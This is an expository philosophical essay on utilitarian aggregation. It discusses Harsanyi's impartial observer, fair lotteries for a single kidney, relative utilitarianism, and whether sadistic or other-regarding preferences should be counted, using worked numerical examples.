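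If acceptance is false, the observer's values for being Olga no longer represent what Olga wants, and the theorem doesn't go through. Greaves and Lederman also show that we can't simply drop acceptance and try to work out who is better off from people's extended preferences. Their proof is abstract, but Olga and Neil can illustrate it. Let both of them think that, in either profession, it is better to be the person who doesn't take the job too seriously. Everyone else agrees. We then have four comparisons:

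- Olga is better off as an academic than as a banker, because she prefers it.
- Being Olga as a banker is better than being Neil as a banker, because everyone prefers it.
- Neil is better off as a banker than as an academic, because he prefers it.
- Being Neil as an academic is better than being Olga as an academic, because everyone prefers it.

This makes the ranking a circle, with Olga the academic at both the top and the bottom. Each person's own preferences are consistent. Olga ranks both academic lives above both banking lives, and Neil does the reverse. The circle comes from respecting each person's preferences about her own life as well as the preferences everyone shares between different people's lives.

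One response is to say that fully informed, rational people always prefer the better life. Then Olga and Neil can't both be informed and rational, and everyone who is will have the same extended preferences, as Harsanyi wanted. But if informed preferences are also what *makes* a life better, the explanation is circular. Greaves and Lederman compare it to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, while counting people as rational only if they believe mathematical truths. Another odd result is that Robert's fully informed preferences can depend on whether Sarah exists, even if he has no concern for her, because they have to match hers. A weaker link between preference and betterness avoids some of these problems, but probably leaves most lives of different people impossible to compare.

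Greaves and Lederman recommend looking elsewhere. One possibility is to compare where outcomes fall in different people's rankings, which is close to giving everyone a scale of the same length. Another is to accept that some facts about strength of preference are basic. We say that one child wants another scoop of ice cream more than a second child does, and this may simply be true, without an explanation in terms of extended preferences. An observer who knew enough such facts could use them to set her multipliers for Dora and Emil without imagining being either of them.

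## Two people with equal claims to one good

A doctor has one kidney and must choose between two patients who need it. Both would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people would tell the doctor to toss a coin. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) uses this example and calls the judgement behind the advice "Diamond Fairness", after the economist Peter Diamond. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), Diamond used a similar case against Harsanyi, whose impartial observer has no reason to prefer tossing a coin to choosing a patient directly.

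In this example, having the kidney is worth 1 to either patient, Ines or Jonas, and going without it is worth 0. Harsanyi's observer has an equal chance of being Ines or Jonas.

- If Ines gets it, the value is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.
- If Jonas gets it, the value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½.
- If the doctor tosses a coin, each patient has an expected utility of ½, so the value is ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½.

The observer doesn't object to the coin toss, but she would be just as happy with a lottery that favoured Ines by 99 to 1, or with a doctor who always picks the person whose name comes first in the alphabet.

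The problem arises even if one does not imagine that one might be Ines or Jonas. Bradley and Stefánsson trace it to a condition they call State Dominance, which implies that two policies are equally good if they lead to equally good outcomes however the uncertainty turns out.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin | Ines gets the kidney | Jonas gets the kidney |
| Give it to Ines | Ines gets the kidney | Ines gets the kidney |

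If it is exactly as good for Jonas to get the kidney as for Ines to get it, the two rows are equally good in both columns, so State Dominance implies that the policies are equally good.

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, mention a seaman called Holmes, who helped to put passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The trial judge said that the sailors should have drawn lots, partly because this puts people with equal rights "upon an equal footing" and partly because it guards against partiality. The second reason is a good one for sailors and doctors, who may have favourites, but it doesn't apply to a judge who is already impartial. If such a judge ought to toss a coin, the reason has to be fairness.

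### Has nature already tossed the coin?

Replying to Diamond in 1975, Harsanyi doubted that lotteries make anything fairer. Even if they did, he thought, an official lottery would be superfluous, because "the great biological lottery produced by nature" has already given everyone an equal chance of being anyone. On this view, Jonas has already had his chance, because he could have been born as Ines.

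Harsanyi gives the example of a government that could reshuffle everybody's genes at random. Hardly anyone would think this an improvement, so nature's lottery seems to be enough. Epstein and Segal agree that there should be no second lottery, but their reason is that once people have their genes, they no longer have equal claims to the best set. Following Amartya Sen, they add that the example is awkward for Harsanyi himself, since a utilitarian would have to be indifferent to the reshuffle.

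In another of their cases, the army must draft one of two people who differ only in eye colour. If there had always been a rule that the green-eyed person goes, nature's assignment of the colours would have been the lottery. Epstein and Segal accept this because they care whether there is a lottery, not who runs it. But this reply requires a rule that was in place beforehand, so a doctor who simply picks Ines over Jonas can't claim that Jonas lost a lottery.

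A related worry is that a judge who likes coin tosses will never stop tossing. If it was unfair to give Ines the kidney without a toss, it may seem just as unfair to give it to her after the coin lands heads, so the doctor should toss again. Epstein and Segal answer that the two claims are no longer equal once Ines has won. They illustrate this with a judge who multiplies two people's expected utilities and so favours equal prospects. There is one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to either person, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person and both together are worth 3. The best plan is to toss for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each then expects ½ × 12 + ½ × 2 = 7, and the product is 49.

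Suppose Ines wins the health. A judge who now starts afresh compares 12 × 2 = 24, for sharing the money as planned, with 10 × 3 = 30, for giving it all to Jonas, and breaks the promise. A judge who still counts what each of them would have had if the coin had landed the other way keeps to the plan, because sharing gives 7 × 7 = 49. Giving Jonas all the money lowers Ines's average to 6 and raises his to 7.5, for a product of 45.

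So a preference for lotteries can be consistent over time if the judge treats past chances as relevant to what should happen next. An omniscient judge would remember the toss, but the memory would not affect its ranking of policies if it ranks them only by the satisfaction they can still produce.

### Putting the unfairness into the outcome

In reply, John Broome keeps State Dominance but changes how the outcomes are described. If the doctor picks Ines without a lottery, Jonas not only goes without a kidney but is also treated unfairly. Suppose this unfairness is as bad as losing 0.2. Then Harsanyi's sum is higher for tossing a coin, which gives a total of 1 whichever way it lands, than for giving Ines the kidney outright, which gives 0.8.

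Bradley and Stefánsson think this is partly right, but they doubt that we can always redescribe the outcomes without contradiction. A contradiction might arise because Harsanyi's axioms assume that the judge can rank any gamble over the outcomes, and also any outcome that is certain to happen. One of the outcomes is now "Ines gets the kidney after a fair toss". Nobody can guarantee her that outcome, because a toss she was certain to win wouldn't be fair.

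The 0.2 may not be a loss to Jonas. If he resents not having had a chance, then he has a preference about how the doctor chooses, and the archangel would have counted it anyway. But if he only wants the kidney and doesn't care how the doctor chooses, the 0.2 is the judge's own opinion of how the doctor treated him. That opinion may be correct, but it doesn't represent anything Jonas wants.

Bradley and Stefánsson prefer to look at what chances are worth to the people who have them. Suppose getting the kidney is worth 1 to each patient and a half chance of it is worth 0.6. Tossing a coin then has a total value of 1.2, which is more than the value of giving the kidney to either of them. The judge can still add up the values of people's prospects, and the reason for the toss comes from the patients. This requires giving up standard expected utility theory. The best-known alternatives, which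 weight outcomes by how they rank from worst to best, can produce the result only with rather special assumptions about how the judge's attitudes fit those of the patients. Bradley and Stefánsson's own theory produces it more naturally, by including chances among the things that people can care about. The judge can care about chances too, so a judge who is concerned with equality may want the toss whatever the patients think about uncertainty, but then the reason for it comes from the judge.

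### Imagined lotteries and real ones

Harsanyi's calculation uses two kinds of lottery. In one, the observer imagines having an equal chance of being Ines or Jonas. The other takes place in the hospital and has real consequences for the patients. Grant, Kajii and colleagues call the first an identity lottery and the second an outcome lottery in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem* (2009), an earlier version of their 2010 revision of Harsanyi's axioms. They also use the terms "accidents of birth" and "life chances".

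An observer who might be either patient, when the kidney is going to Ines, has a half chance of ending up with it. So does an observer who knows that she will be Ines, when the doctor is going to toss a coin. Harsanyi treats these as equivalent. Grant and colleagues don't assume this. They require coherent preferences from each person about the lotteries which that person faces, so the patients must be coherent about outcome lotteries and the observer about identity lotteries. The observer must still accept Ines's ranking if she knows that she will be Ines. Provided that no option is worse for somebody and better for nobody, they prove that the value of a policy in a case like this one is

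½ × φ₁(expected utility of Ines) + ½ × φ₂(expected utility of Jonas),

where φ₁ and φ₂ are increasing functions that may be curved. The table uses the same function for both patients.

| φ(*u*) | Kidney to Ines | Coin |
|---|---|---|
| *u* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| √*u* | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| *u*² | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The straight line gives Harsanyi's result. With the square root, where each further gain in a person's prospects counts for less, the observer prefers to toss the coin. Grant and colleagues prove more generally that an observer likes real lotteries at least as much as imagined ones if and only if none of her curves bends upwards. She is always indifferent between the two only if her curves are straight, which makes her a utilitarian.

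There could be a reason for the last row, though it looks perverse. If everyone in a society hates uncertainty and the observer doesn't mind it much, she may prefer to take the risk in her imagination and let people know their fates from birth.

The square root also works when the claims are slightly unequal. Suppose the kidney is worth only 0.9 to Jonas. Harsanyi's observer would give it to Ines without a toss. With the square root, a coin toss scores 0.69, while giving the kidney to Ines outright scores 0.5, and the best policy is a lottery that favours Ines by about 53 to 47. (These figures are an illustration, not from the paper.) That seems closer to what most people mean by fairness, since it would be strange if a tiny difference in benefit took away Jonas's whole chance.

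Grant and colleagues also consider observers who all know exactly how well off each person would be in every situation, on a scale that allows comparisons between people. These observers can still disagree about the coin, even though neither patient's preferences are in doubt, because the scale doesn't determine how they feel about imagined lotteries as opposed to real ones. So enough information about people's welfare need not lead every impartial judge to the same verdict.

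Ma and Safra (2016), in *Fairness and Utilitarianism without Independence*, show how much depends on treating real and imagined lotteries alike. Their version of Diamond's case has the same numbers, 1 for the person who gets the good and 0 for the other. Suppose an observer considers the two kinds of lottery interchangeable. She is also indifferent between being Ines or Jonas with the kidney, and between being Ines or Jonas without it. She can reason as follows.

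1. If the kidney goes to Ines and I may be either patient, I have a half chance of getting it. This is as good as being Ines for certain and facing a coin toss.
2. It is also as good as being Jonas for certain and facing a coin toss, for the same reason.
3. So the toss is equally good for me whichever patient I am, and it must be just as good if I don't know which I am.
4. Tossing the coin is therefore exactly as good as giving the kidney to Ines.

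This argument doesn't require the observer to maximise expected utility, so rejecting only that part of Harsanyi's theory won't help a defender of the coin. Ma and Safra's general theorem adds a weak principle of fairness, that when two people disagree about two policies, a lottery between the policies is at least as good as the less favoured one. Together with a few other conditions, this makes the observer a utilitarian. Someone who positively wants the doctor to toss a coin must therefore think that a real chance is worth more than an imagined one. This seems right, because an imagined chance is of no use to Jonas.

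### How does the judge know that the claims are equal?

So far we have assumed that the kidney is worth 1 to both patients. In a real hospital, someone would have to find out what it is worth to each of them. Bradley and Stefánsson mention need, benefit and time on the waiting list, but time on the waiting list isn't a preference. Jonas may have waited a year longer than Ines and want the kidney no more than she does. Broome's theory of fairness is about claims in this sense. As *Treating Broome Fairly* explains, the theory starts from the principle "Treat equal claims equally", and whether Jonas has been treated fairly depends on how the doctor treated Ines.

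An archangel that weighs only preferences has to treat "equal claims" as "equally strong preferences", so it needs a common unit of strength. Neither the motorist's role reversal nor Harsanyi's gambles supplied one. Ma and Safra get one from an axiom of impartiality, which says that it is equally good to be any person who gets the best possible outcome, and likewise for the worst. They borrow their defence of the axiom from the economist Edi Karni. People's choices give us no reason to rank one person's favourite option above another's, so a judge who did so would be biased or would be relying on something other than their preferences.

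*Relative utilitarianism* turns this idea into a rule. It scales each person's expected-utility function so that her best option gets 1 and her worst gets 0, and then adds up the results. If *u* is any such function for Ines, her scaled value for an option *x* is

(*u*(*x*) − *u*(worst)) / (*u*(best) − *u*(worst)).

Multiplying her numbers by ten changes nothing, because the ten cancels out. This removes the problem Ana and Ben had with the concert and the film, where changing the units changed the winner.

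A recent argument for the rule adds one axiom to Harsanyi's aggregation theorem. Suppose Ines prefers *p* to *q*, Jonas prefers *q* to *p* equally strongly, and everyone else is indifferent. The axiom requires the judge to be indifferent too. Ines's preference has strength 0.3 if going from *q* to *p* is worth as much to her as an extra 30 percentage points on her chance of getting her best option instead of her worst.

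To see why equal weights follow, remember that Harsanyi's theorem already makes the judge's ranking a weighted sum. Call the weights *a* for Ines and *b* for Jonas. If they have opposed preferences of strength 0.3 and nobody else minds, moving from *q* to *p* changes the sum by 0.3*a* − 0.3*b*. The judge is indifferent, so this must be zero, and *a* = *b*. The argument works for every pair of people as long as their preferences are varied enough for such conflicts to arise. (It is enough that, for each person, there are two lotteries about which only she has a preference.)

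The axiom's implications depend mostly on how strength is defined, although the axiom itself sounds hard to reject. That definition, like the scale from 0 to 1 for Ana and Ben, counts the distance from worst to best as equal for everyone. This amounts to a moral decision to treat people as if they all had the same capacity to gain and lose.

The decision makes the two claims in Diamond's case equal automatically. If there are only two options and two people want opposite things, each of them gets a 1 for one option and a 0 for the other. Jonas might need the kidney to survive and Ines might want it for a collection of medical specimens, and their claims would still be equal under the rule. The motorist's and the cyclist's claims would also be equal, however strong or weak their preferences were.

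### Adding an option

Adding a third option can make the scaled values differ. Suppose Ines and Jonas have inherited a piano from their aunt. Option *x* gives it to Ines and *y* gives it to Jonas. If these are the only options, they tie at 1 each. The executor then mentions *z*, sending the piano to the scrapyard. Ines would hate that, and by comparison she hardly minds whether she or Jonas gets it. Jonas wants the piano for himself and otherwise doesn't care what happens to it.

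| | *x*: Ines has it | *y*: Jonas has it | *z*: scrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Jonas | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | **1.8** | 0 |

Jonas's preference for *y* now wins. Nobody has changed their mind about anything, and nobody wants to scrap the piano.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* defends this kind of dependence. Its opening example, from the economist David Pearce, involves five children. Under *x*, four of them get 1001 toys and the fifth dies of an illness. Under *y*, the four get 1000 toys and the fifth is cured. If we know only which option each child prefers, *x* wins by four votes to one. To see how little the extra toy matters, we have to compare it with something that matters more. The paper therefore adds four unavailable options, in each of which one of the first four children dies. On a scale that includes these, losing a toy might lower a child's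 score from 1 to 0.999. The scores then total 4 for *x* and almost 5 for *y*.

The paper gives two versions of relative utilitarianism. One scales each person's preferences by the options on the menu, and the other by every option possible in the setting. The first version doesn't solve the toy problem, because with only *x* and *y* on the menu, each of the four children still gets 1 for the extra toy, and *x* wins. An example of Sen's about manners supports the first version. Someone may decline the last apple in a bowl but take that same apple if there is a second one, so it can be reasonable for the ranking of two options to depend on what else is on offer.

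Under the menu version, a new option can change the ranking of the old ones only if someone finds it better than all of them, or worse than all of them, as Ines did the scrapyard. Otherwise, everybody already had something equally good available, perhaps a lottery. This restriction is sensible, but it leaves plenty of room for manipulation. If Ines's friends find an option that Jonas dreads, so that *x* rises to 0.9 on his scale, the totals become 1.9 for *x* and 1.8 for *y*, and Ines gets the piano after all.

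Scaling by every possible option prevents this, since nobody can then change the result by adding or removing options. But it makes the ranking depend on people's worst fears. If Jonas dreads a painful death far more than Ines does, his scale is longer, so his wish for the piano takes up a smaller part of it and counts for less. Someone also has to decide which possibilities belong to the setting. The paper criticises an earlier theory for letting the planner handpick the outcomes that count, but a planner who may define the setting has some of the same freedom.

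The choice of scale can matter for ordinary policy. In one of the paper's examples, a firm can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. The usual measure of consumers' welfare, the amount buyers would have been willing to pay beyond the price, is $71,250 with separate prices and $82,500 with a single price, so it favours the single price. On a scale where 1 is what each group would gain if the product were free, separate prices give students and adults 0.25 each, while the single price gives students about 0.06 and adults about 0.33. Separate prices therefore do better on this scale if the groups are the same size.

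An archangel that knew how strong everybody's preferences were would not need any of these scales. It would already know whether Ines or Jonas wants the piano more, and would learn nothing new from adding the scrapyard. Relative utilitarianism is better suited to a judge who lacks this knowledge or thinks it would be wrong to use it.

### One system of desire

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls made a more general objection to judges of this kind. He described the utilitarian's ideal observer as a perfectly sympathetic spectator who takes on everybody's desires, organises them into one system, and satisfies as much of it as possible, much as a sensible person does with her own desires. This description fits Hare's archangel almost exactly. Rawls argued that this approach amounts to "conflating all persons into one", and that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction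 between persons".

Chappell and Meissner (2023) point out in *The Separateness of Persons Objection* that many arguments for utilitarianism don't treat society as one big person, so an objection to that step needn't refute the theory. Hare's argument does depend on such a step, but he replied that equal concern for people means giving equal weight to their interests, as a prudent person does with her own interests at different times. In his view, this doesn't deny that people are separate.

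The usual answer to Hare is that one person's gain doesn't compensate another person for a loss. Someone who suffers pain at the dentist also keeps the teeth, but if Jonas loses the kidney to Ines, nothing makes up for it. As the philosopher Robert Nozick said of people who are used in this way, his is "the only life he has". Chappell and Meissner reply that Ines has only one life too, and that if we could never make one person worse off for another's benefit, we couldn't tax the rich to help the poor. This seems enough to show that uncompensated losses can be justified. In the hospital they are also unavoidable, because one patient will go without a kidney whatever the doctor does. Still, the difference from the dentist helps to explain why the doctor should toss a coin. A woman who can satisfy only one of her own two equally strong wishes may pick either, whereas Jonas and Ines are separate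 people who are each owed a fair chance.

Another worry is that utilitarians treat people as replaceable. Chappell and Meissner imagine Connie, who has enough antivenom for only one of two poison victims and is as indifferent between them as she would be between a $20 note and two tens. Something is clearly wrong with her indifference. But a utilitarian can care about each victim separately, and would then be torn between them, like an art lover who has to smother a fire with one painting to save five others. This is a good reply to the worry about Connie's feelings, but it doesn't give her a reason to toss a coin, because she could be painfully torn and still think it makes no moral difference how she chooses.

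Some critics object to adding up different people's interests at all. In an example by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, in severe pain, and the station can free him only by interrupting a football match. It seems that the station should free him however many people are watching. Derek Parfit suggested that Jones might matter more because he is so much worse off than the viewers, which is compatible with adding. Parfit also argued against refusing to add. Suppose we would always rather give one person an extra year of life than give any number of others an extra minute each. In a community of just over a million people, we face this choice once for each person, and each time we choose the year. Everyone gains a year, but if we had chosen the minutes, everyone would have gained about a million of them, which is nearly two years.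 This is a strong argument against a policy of refusing to add, but it is less clear that it applies to Jones, since his rescue isn't one of a long series from which everybody benefits in turn.

Rawls's objection is therefore mainly about how the archangel trades preferences off, and much less about how it represents them. The archangel can record that Ines and Jonas each want the kidney with strength 1 without merging the two patients. Hare's method does make it easier to lose track of them, because the archangel acquires both preferences as its own, and it may then seem natural to settle the conflict as if it were between two of its own wishes. But the archangel could keep a note of where each preference came from. Suppose that one concert ticket is available this week and another next week, that Ines and Jonas both want each ticket, and that each ticket is worth 1 to whoever gets it. The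 total is 2 whether Ines gets both tickets or they get one each, so a judge who only adds has no reason to prefer either outcome. If the judge also remembers whose preferences they are, it can give Jonas the second ticket because Ines got the first.

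## The sadists and their victim: preferences a judge may refuse to count

Nobody could blame Ines or Jonas for wanting a kidney, but other preferences are harder to respect. Suppose a guard can hit his prisoner, Vera, or leave her alone, and has no preference. Twenty onlookers would each mildly like him to hit her (+1), and Vera is strongly against it (−10). A judge who copies every preference at its true strength and adds them up gets 20 × 1 − 10 = +10, and approves of hitting her.

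Hare's procedure of extending one preference at a time would have protected Vera, since no single onlooker's +1 outweighs her 10. But it would also have let the teacher cycle to work however many students were waiting. The repairs that allow John's and Mary's preferences to be added together also allow this for the onlookers' preferences, which together outweigh Vera's. Harsanyi's observer also approves, because with equal multipliers she has twenty chances in 21 of being an onlooker, and the average is positive, at 10/21.

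Adding up people's preferences is only part of what is disturbing here. The onlookers want Vera to suffer, whereas the football viewers in Scanlon's example would be happy to watch their match with Jones safely out of the transmitter room.

### Hare's appeal to real cases

Hare first met this problem in the case of the fanatic. In 1963 he conceded that someone could escape his argument by caring so much about an ideal, such as that debtors deserve a hard time, that they would accept the hard time themselves if they were a debtor. In *Ethical theory and utilitarianism* (1976), Hare rules out this escape by treating ideals as one more kind of desire. When I decide what to prescribe, I set aside all my own desires, including my ideals. I count them only when I consider my own position as one of the people affected, and I give them no more weight than anyone else's.

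This leaves the fanatic whose desire is strong enough to outweigh all opposing desires. Hare accepts that if a Nazi's desire to have no Jews around him were that strong, "it ought to be satisfied". But he replies that no actual Nazi had such a desire, and that we are never likely to meet a fanatic "of this heroic stature".

Hare gives a similar answer about sadists. He counts their desires in proportion to their strength, but expects the total almost never to favour them. The victim normally suffers more than the sadist enjoys, sadists can often find substitute pleasures or even a cure, and letting sadists act on their desires has enormous side effects.

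We can apply these reasons to Vera's case. She minds more than any one onlooker, but the numbers already include that, so it doesn't help her. A substitute might help. If each onlooker would get 0.6 from an openly staged fight between actors, the total would be 12, which is more than 10. Side effects might also help. If what the guard did slightly frightened 200 people in the town, at −0.1 each, the total would fall from +10 to −10. So Hare is probably right that a fully described real case would seldom favour the onlookers.

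His confidence about fanatics is less convincing, because it concerns how intensely one person can want something, and many weak preferences can together outweigh a strong one. If Vera's aversion were −1,000, 1,001 lukewarm onlookers would outweigh it, and a broadcast can easily reach that many. Malicious preferences are also not always idle wishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Hare notes that the strength of a preference about other people is hard to judge when the person does nothing about it. But Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes "money burning" and similar games in which economists study whether people will make others worse off at a cost to themselves. This is evidence that some ill will is real, though not that it ever outweighs the harm.

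Hare can also repeat his reply about the sheriff, that our horror belongs to the intuitive level. He adds that principles at that level are for situations people will actually meet, so our reactions to fantastic cases shouldn't count against his theory. But this defence applies only to human beings. Hare says that an archangel, with its superhuman knowledge, can consider fantastic cases and give an answer in any case "one cares to describe". If we describe Vera's case with no substitutes and no side effects, the archangel's answer is that the guard should hit her.

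Some objections don't need a fantastic case. *Evil pleasure* considers a rape by several men. The victim's suffering always outweighs their pleasure, so a utilitarian condemns the act. Yet each additional attacker's pleasure counts slightly in favour of the act, although most people think more attackers make the crime worse. In Vera's case, the total is −7 with three onlookers and −6 with four. Hare could correctly answer that a small good on the wrong side excuses nobody, but he would still be accepting that the fourth onlooker's enjoyment is a reason, however weak, for hitting her, which the critic finds odious.

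### Corrupt preferences

The archangel may never acquire the onlookers' preferences, a possibility Rabinowicz raises as an objection to Conditional Reflection. I may know that I would want to cause pain if I had a sadistic disposition. It doesn't follow that I now want to cause pain in the case where I am a sadist, or that I now want the enjoyment I would get from it. I regard the preference I would have as corrupt, so I don't endorse it.

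If a judge reasons like this about all twenty onlookers, it acquires only Vera's −10, and the problem disappears. But Rabinowicz's objection is about preferences that are corrupt *by my present lights*, and people disagree about which preferences are corrupt. A stern judge might consider Vera's dread of a blow cowardly and refuse to acquire that instead. The judge's own values then decide whose preferences it takes on, so it doesn't represent everybody.

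Hare can't easily accept the exception in any case. His answer to the fanatic, such as a Nazi who would impose his ideals on others, was that we must set aside all our ideals when we decide what to prescribe. A judge who has done that has no ideals left by which to dismiss the Nazi's preferences or call the onlookers' corrupt. Hare could still discount preferences that rest on ignorance or confusion, since he counts only what people would want if they were perfectly prudent. But he doesn't rely on this in his answer about sadists, and it would exclude sadistic preferences only if cruelty were always some kind of mistake.

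### Leaving out malice

Harsanyi excludes malevolent preferences outright. This is separate from a milder correction he makes first, which replaces people's "manifest" preferences, shown by their behaviour, with their "true" ones, which they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a calm state of mind. *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992) gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it works better than A. His informed preference is for A. Harsanyi also sets aside "spurious" preferences, such as a compulsive hand-washer's, or a taste that someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable.

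The informed-preference theory uses the person's own standard. If a doctor gives Ron medicine A, Ron will presumably be grateful once he learns the facts, so we can fairly say the doctor acted on his behalf. The theory also protects unusual preferences. Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly, and nobody who respects informed preferences could overrule him.

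Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects that even this correction, which sets aside rash or excited choices, makes Harsanyi's theory inconsistent and a potential threat to individual freedom. The threat is clearest with excited choices. People who have just fallen in love or joined a protest are excited, as is a crowd cheering the guard, and someone has to decide which of them are making choices that don't reflect what they really want.

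Some of Vera's onlookers may be cheering only because their friends are. The milder correction would remove their preferences, but not those of a calm, well-informed sadist. So Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), excludes all "clearly antisocial preferences", including sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they are people's true preferences. This removes all twenty +1s and leaves a total of −10.

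His reason is that utilitarian duties come from general goodwill and sympathy, and no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige me to help him hurt another out of malice. A sadist remains a member of the moral community, "but not with his whole personality". His theorems make no use of this attractive idea, since they derive the formula from coherent choices among gambles. If the observer knows that she will be an onlooker, the principle of acceptance makes her rank the options as that onlooker does, malice included, so goodwill has to be added as a separate moral premise.

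It is also hard to say which preferences to exclude. Someone whose employer has cheated him may resent it and want the employer to pay a fine, and it is unclear whether that resentment is antisocial. Harsanyi mentions the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who would count only "legitimate" interests, but admits that Nelson offered no clear criterion for identifying them.

Unlike Ron, the calm sadist can't recognise the corrected preference as his own. The judge may know exactly what he wants and how much he wants it, but it decides on moral grounds that his wish should not affect the outcome. That is surely the right decision about Vera, but it means the judge no longer represents the sadist on this matter.

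### Leaving out preferences about other people

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin tried to justify excluding some preferences by appealing to equality, which utilitarians themselves claim to respect. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished *personal* preferences, about what we get ourselves, from *external* preferences, about what others get. He thought counting external preferences gives some people more than their share of influence.

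Suppose that Kemal and Lotte both need the last place in a clinic, and each wants it with strength 1. Three neighbours who like Kemal also want him to have it, each with strength 1. The sum counts Kemal's treatment once through his own preference and three more times through his neighbours', so he wins by 4 to 1 and Lotte loses because fewer people like her. This is the double-counting argument for counting only personal preferences, which would restore the tie.

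The argument has some force, but "double counting" isn't quite the right description. Four people have four preferences, and the judge counts each of them once. Kemal's treatment gets counted several times only if we are meant to add up benefits to the person treated. Someone who assumes that is no longer asking how to satisfy as many preferences as possible, but how to treat Kemal and Lotte fairly, which may well be the better question.

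The filter also removes kind preferences. If Vera's mother desperately wants the guard to leave her daughter alone (−5), the filter excludes her preference along with the onlookers'. One might accept this, since Vera's own −10 is enough once the onlookers' preferences are excluded. But it is odd to say that the judge represents the mother while counting only what she wants for herself.

The filter may also let through some preferences it is meant to exclude. Some of the onlookers may not care about Vera at all and just want the thrill of watching. Because they would feel the thrill themselves, their preference for it looks personal. Dworkin recognised that personal and external preferences are sometimes impossible to separate. For example, a bigot's preference for working among people of his own race is about his own working day, but it is also prejudiced.

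The economist Ng also wants to ignore concern for other people's welfare, whether kind or malicious, but he would count the feelings it produces, including the mother's grief and the onlookers' thrill.

### Facing the facts

Richard Brandt proposed a way to filter preferences without a moral premise. He counts a desire as rational if it survives "cognitive psychotherapy", which, according to Adler, means confronting the desire with relevant information, pictured repeatedly and "in an ideally vivid way".

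The test depends on a theory about where desires come from. According to the abstract of Brandt's essay in Fehige and Wessels's *Preferences* (1998), people come to want a kind of event more if they have associated it with pleasant events in the past. This process can go wrong, and reflection can then undo its effects. The abstract lists seven faults that reflection may expose:

- picturing the facts inadequately
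- the influence of a passing mood or need
- generalising from abnormal cases
- overlooking something unpleasant about the thing desired
- failing to tell different things apart
- having picked the preference up from teachers
- false or unjustified beliefs.

Several of these could easily apply to Vera's audience. Suppose that five onlookers believe a false rumour that she informed on their friends, four are drunk, and three dislike her because her accent reminds them of a cruel schoolteacher. (Harsanyi has a very similar example of resentment spreading to the wrong person.) If all twelve lose their preference after facing the facts, the total is 8 − 10 = −2, and the judge tells the guard to leave her alone.

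This result depends on the onlookers, however, because the test doesn't guarantee that cruelty rests on a mistake about the facts. If eleven preferences survive, the total is +1. Brandt also says that vivid reflection can strengthen a preference. A committed sadist who has pictured Vera's pain only dimly may like it better when he pictures it well. If the eight remaining onlookers' preferences strengthen from 1 to 1.5 each, the total is 12 − 10 = +2.

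The table compares the filters for two kinds of onlooker, assuming in the Brandt row that eight preferences survive at their original strength.

| | Onlookers who want Vera to suffer | Onlookers who want the thrill |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | +10 | +10 |
| Harsanyi: no antisocial preferences | −10 | −10 |
| Dworkin: personal preferences only | −10 | +10 |
| Brandt: only what survives the facts | −2 | −2 |

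Only Harsanyi's filter reliably protects Vera, and it relies on an openly moral premise. Brandt's filter stays closest to what the onlookers themselves would accept, but it protects her only if they turn out to be mistaken. Even so, it represents people as they would be after the treatment. The encyclopedia entry on Hare raises the concern that this leaves indefinite scope for paternalism, and that there may be no fact about what a person would want if she knew everything (a problem discussed in the next case).

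Hare adopted much of Brandt's test. Daskal does not object to Brandt's own use of it, but worries about combining it with Conditional Reflection. One difficulty arises when the judge imagines being a drunk onlooker. If it imagines being him exactly as he is, it should acquire his drunken +1. If it imagines being him sober and well informed, it is no longer imagining his actual position, and it needs some other reason to care what he would want in that state.

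The right correction also depends on what the judge will use the preferences for. Adler points out that satisfying a person's actual preferences needn't benefit her. He would measure how well her life is going only by preferences that are rational, well informed and self-interested. He would require an ideal advisor's preferences about what is morally better to be impartial instead. An onlooker's disinterested wish for Vera to suffer isn't self-interested, so it wouldn't count towards his own well-being. If he offers it as a moral opinion, the judge has to ask whether he would hold it from an impartial standpoint. Hare's archangel applies neither test and treats the wish simply as a preference with a strength.

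### The last word on one's own life

A recent paper, *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, instead leaves people's preferences about each other uncorrected but limits what they can influence. It describes a social outcome as a list of what happens to each person. It assumes that each person's utility is the sum of a part that depends only on their own outcome and a part that depends only on everyone else's. Under its central axiom, individual sovereignty, if two options differ only in what happens to one person, society must rank them as that person does.

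If society's preferences among gambles are also coherent, its utility function must have the form

*W* = *a*₁*s*₁ + *a*₂*s*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*s*ₙ,

where *s*₁ is the first person's utility from her own outcome, and so on, and all the weights are positive. What people want for each other can affect the weights, but nothing else.

Suppose the guard hits Vera in a closed cell, and the onlookers merely like the idea of it. The options then differ only for her, so she decides, whether twenty people or twenty million want her to suffer. The same rule prevents the judge from making her wear a seatbelt for her own sake.

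If the onlookers watch, however, what they see is arguably part of their own outcomes, so hitting Vera changes the outcomes of 21 people at once and the sovereignty axiom doesn't apply. The paper gives a similar example in which three people must share out three houses. Nobody can move unless somebody else does, so sovereignty places no restriction on society's ranking. With a fourth, empty house, it would restrict the ranking again, because people could move one at a time. Similarly, a convincing fake blow would allow Vera's outcome to change without changing what the onlookers see. If the onlookers can also look away one by one, the formula applies again. With equal weights, a real blow scores 20 − 10 = 10 and a fake one scores 20, so the judge prefers the fake.

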